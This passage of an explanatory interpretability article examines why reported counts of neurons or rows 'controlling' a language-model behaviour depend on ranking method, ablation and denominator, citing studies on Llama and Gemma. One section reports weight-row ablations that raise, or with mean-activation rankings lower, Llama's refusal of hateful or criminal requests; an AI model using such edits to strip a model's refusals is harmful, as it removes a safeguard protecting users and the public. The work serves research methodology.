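Counting connections instead of units changes the scale again. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons for agreement and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

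### The name of a ranking method may not be enough

Two papers can both use integrated gradients and still rank the units differently, because one version of the method interpolates the whole input between two sentences and another interpolates the units' activations directly.

Arora and colleagues report results for both versions on a benchmark of circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Averaged over five tasks, the version that moves the input scored 0.10 and the version that moves the activations scored 0.16. The difference was larger on easy science questions, where they scored 0.11 and 0.30. Random circuits scored 0.74.

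The label "RelP" also doesn't fully specify a method. Arora and colleagues calculate its modified gradient on the original sentence and score the logit difference, while Li and Subramani calculate it on the altered sentence and score the log probability of the correct answer. A count is reproducible only if the paper gives the formula and the input used to evaluate it.

### The same size but different units

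Researchers can also hold the size of the sets roughly constant and check whether two methods select the same units. Li and Subramani did this for the circuits they found with integrated gradients and RelP. They measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The index makes overlap look smaller than many readers would expect. If two sets of equal size have an index of J, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its members with the other. The third column below applies this formula. The last column gives the index for two random sets, each with 10% of the components or 1% of the neurons, roughly the sizes of these circuits.

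| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Shared part of each set, if equal in size | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods, same task, heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 | 37% | 0.05 |
| Two methods, same task, neurons | 0.16 | 28% | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients, two different tasks, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 72% | 0.05 |

For heads and MLP blocks, changing the ranking method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task does. The opposite is usually true of neurons. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for the two sets of science questions, while those found by different methods overlap with an index of 0.16, about 30 times the level expected by chance.

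Low overlap between the units two methods select can mean that one method chose the wrong units, or that both chose units that matter. For heads and MLP blocks, the first explanation fits better. Ablating the integrated-gradients circuits did about five times as much damage, relative to random controls, as ablating the RelP circuits. However, in the two Gemma 2 models, the integrated-gradients circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, which most tasks need.

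Ablating either method's neuron circuits did about the same damage on average, although the two methods chose mostly different neurons. The neurons they share might account for most of that damage. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the shared neurons and each method's remaining neurons separately.

The ablation method also affects which of two equally large circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues altered a published circuit of eight attention heads that completes acronyms. The worse of two versions got the better faithfulness score in 7.8% of pairs when ablated activations were replaced with those from other prompts, 20.2% with means, and 33.8% with zeros. Saying that eight heads perform the task therefore doesn't specify which eight or how well they perform it.

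### Stable rankings that select the wrong units

*Faithfulness to Refusal*, from July 2026, tests whether ranking methods separate important units from unimportant ones. Each unit is a row of a weight matrix that produces one output of an attention or MLP projection. The experimenters ranked all 1,376,256 rows of Llama 3.1 8B with several methods, then zeroed a growing share from the top or the bottom of each ranking. If a ranking is good, removing its bottom rows should do little harm.

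They also checked how much each ranking changed when they used 8 texts instead of 128. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between the two rankings, and the other columns give perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 10.6 for the intact model. "LRP" is layer-wise relevance propagation, which RelP takes its coefficients from. The combined method averages each row's rank under LRP and integrated gradients.

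| Ranking method | Agreement, 8 and 128 texts | Without bottom 5% | Without bottom 30% | Without top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size × input size | 0.9998 | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 13.3 | 97.8 | 653,000 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 12.6 | 66.1 | 3,260,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 71.3 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Random | – | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 |

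The two most stable rankings are the worst at identifying dispensable rows. They give nearly the same order on 8 texts as on 128, but the bottom 5% of each ranking includes rows that the model needs.

Testing only the top-ranked rows would not have revealed this problem with mean activation, because removing its top 5% ruined the model just as removing integrated gradients' top 5% did. Mean activation ranks some essential rows first and others last. A researcher who used it to find a small destructive set could report that set's effect correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that the remaining rows matter less.

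The paper summarises each method by subtracting the perplexity without the bottom rows from the perplexity without the top rows. LRP has the largest difference at 30%, but this mostly reflects which ruined model has the higher perplexity. A model is useless at a perplexity of either one million or eight million, so the results for the bottom rows are more informative. By that measure, LRP does worse than integrated gradients. The random results are also noisy, since removing a random 5% of the rows produced perplexities of both 5,647 and 101.

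In the same data, the number of rows the model can do without depends on the ranking method. If perplexity may at most double, to 21.2, between 10% and 15% of the rows (at least 137,000) can be removed using integrated gradients or the combined method. With every other method in the table, perplexity reaches that limit before 5% of the rows, or about 69,000, are removed. Here the count is a *lower* bound, because a better ranking might find more dispensable rows.

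### What follows if two different sets both work?

The second half of *Faithfulness to Refusal* concerns rows that make a model comply with harmful requests. The experimenters scored each row by how strongly it pushed the next word away from refusal on harmful prompts, minus the same measure on matched harmless prompts. They also lowered the rank of rows that matter for ordinary text. Zeroing the top rows should then make the model refuse more often.

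On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing the rows ranked highest by LRP, integrated gradients or a combination of the two raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows ranked highest by mean activation instead lowered refusal of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

Yet LRP and integrated gradients selected largely different rows. The Jaccard index between their top 1% was 0.03 to 0.06 in each of four models and for every type of harm. Since the two sets are equal in size, this means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in each set are shared. The paper describes the overlap as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, which is a share of the two sets combined. For hate and crime, LRP worked best with 2% of the rows, so the overlap between the sets that produced the high refusal rates may differ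 somewhat.

Results like this undermine the phrase "*the* neurons for refusal". Suppose two sets of 50 neurons have none in common, and ablating either set destroys a behaviour. Neither is the only set that "controls" the behaviour. The behaviour also depends on more than 50 neurons, because it fails when either set is missing.

In the earlier example, any three of the six neurons are enough to change the answer, so 20 different sets of three would work. The smallest effective set has three neurons, but all six can affect the answer.

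Two disjoint sets of units can be backups for each other if each produces the behaviour when it is the only set kept, but not if removing either one is enough to destroy the behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* describes refusal as redundant because many different edits can produce it. Its results show that many different ablations can switch the model from complying to refusing, which is not evidence of several independent refusal mechanisms.

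One can reply that a set doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Someone who wants to edit a model needs a set with a strong, reproducible effect and acceptable side effects, even if another set would also work. *Faithfulness to Refusal* takes this position and explicitly doesn't claim that its rows are necessary or unique. It supports the weaker claim with random controls that had the same number of rows in each layer. For crime, refusal was 92.6% with the LRP rows zeroed and 26.4% on average with the random rows zeroed. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found likewise recurred across different groups of prompts, and ablating them had a drastic effect.

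This reply is convincing when the goal is to edit the model, although the refusal edit had substantial side effects. The model refused 57% to 88% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 30%, and in the settings for hate and crime it lost 22 to 34 percentage points of accuracy on school math problems. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to explain how the model decides, because a list that omits most of the contributing units is a poor explanation.

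Using the same method doesn't justify comparing counts between models. Integrated gradients installed refusal better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods performed about equally well on two 8-billion-parameter models. If one method needs 50 units in the first model and 500 in the second, the behaviour may be less concentrated in the second, or the method may work less well on that model.

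### Percentages with different denominators

Researchers often report a count as a share of the network, but they divide by different totals, even for the same model, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable. The table shows 200 units as a percentage of several totals for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the total includes | Total | 200 units as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 19.5% |
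| MLP neurons in layers 11 to 31 | 301,056 | 0.066% |
| All MLP neurons | 458,752 | 0.044% |
| Rows and columns, as reported by Ji and colleagues | 1,245,184 | 0.016% |
| Rows, as in *Faithfulness to Refusal* | 1,376,256 | 0.015% |
| MLP neurons, counted separately at each of five tokens | 2,293,760 | 0.009% |

The 200 neurons look five times as rare in the last row as in the third only because the last row's total counts each neuron once per token. That total would be wrong for neurons ablated at every token, since each of them would then count as five units.

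An error in the total number of units is easy to miss because these percentages are tiny. Nous Research's *Refusal Circuit*, an interactive map of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gives their share of all MLP neurons as 0.087%, but the correct figure is 0.044%. The published figure would be right for a model with about 229,000 MLP neurons, which is half the real number and close to the total for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

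A correct percentage can also mislead if the units counted are parts of larger units. In Llama's MLP, each neuron's activation is the product of two signals, each computed from its own row of weights. Zeroing either row sets the activation to zero, so zeroing both counts as two rows but disables only one neuron.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* reports that 77.6% of LRP's top 1% of rows in Llama are of these two types. Ablating these roughly 10,700 rows silences between 5,300 and 10,700 neurons, depending on how many rows belong to the same neuron. Ablating the top 1% of rows therefore silences between 1.2% and 2.3% of the MLP neurons, in addition to ablating the other rows in the set.

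Circuit size can also be counted in connections. Geng and colleagues use published circuits with 963, 235 and 24 connections for three tasks, and the one with eight attention heads for the fourth. The eight heads can't be compared directly with the 24 connections, because keeping a head usually means keeping all its outgoing connections, and their number depends on how many later components can receive its output.

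### What to report with a count

The claim "200 neurons control subject-verb agreement" omits how the neurons were chosen and tested. A complete statement could read: "In Llama 3.1 8B, we ranked MLP neurons by RelP on 300 sentence pairs from each of four templates. We then kept the top-ranked neurons, set all other MLP neurons to their means, and tested on 40 new pairs from the same template. On average, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, recovered nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to the logit difference." The paper should also give the total number of units in the pool and state whether that total counts a neuron separately at each token.

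Reporting the effect at every tested k is more useful than reporting a single count, because readers can apply their own threshold. Two studies might report 50 and 200 units only because one required half of the effect and the other required 90%. If both report the effect at each k, a reader can compare them at the same threshold, provided that the units, ablation, score and data also match.

Ranking the units with a second method shows how much the count depends on the choice of method. The researcher should report how much the two top-k sets overlap, the effect of ablating each set, and the effect of ablating only the units they share. If the second method reaches the same threshold with fewer units, its count becomes the new upper bound. If it reaches the threshold with different units, the paper can still report the count but should describe the set as one that reaches the threshold rather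 than as the set responsible for the behaviour.
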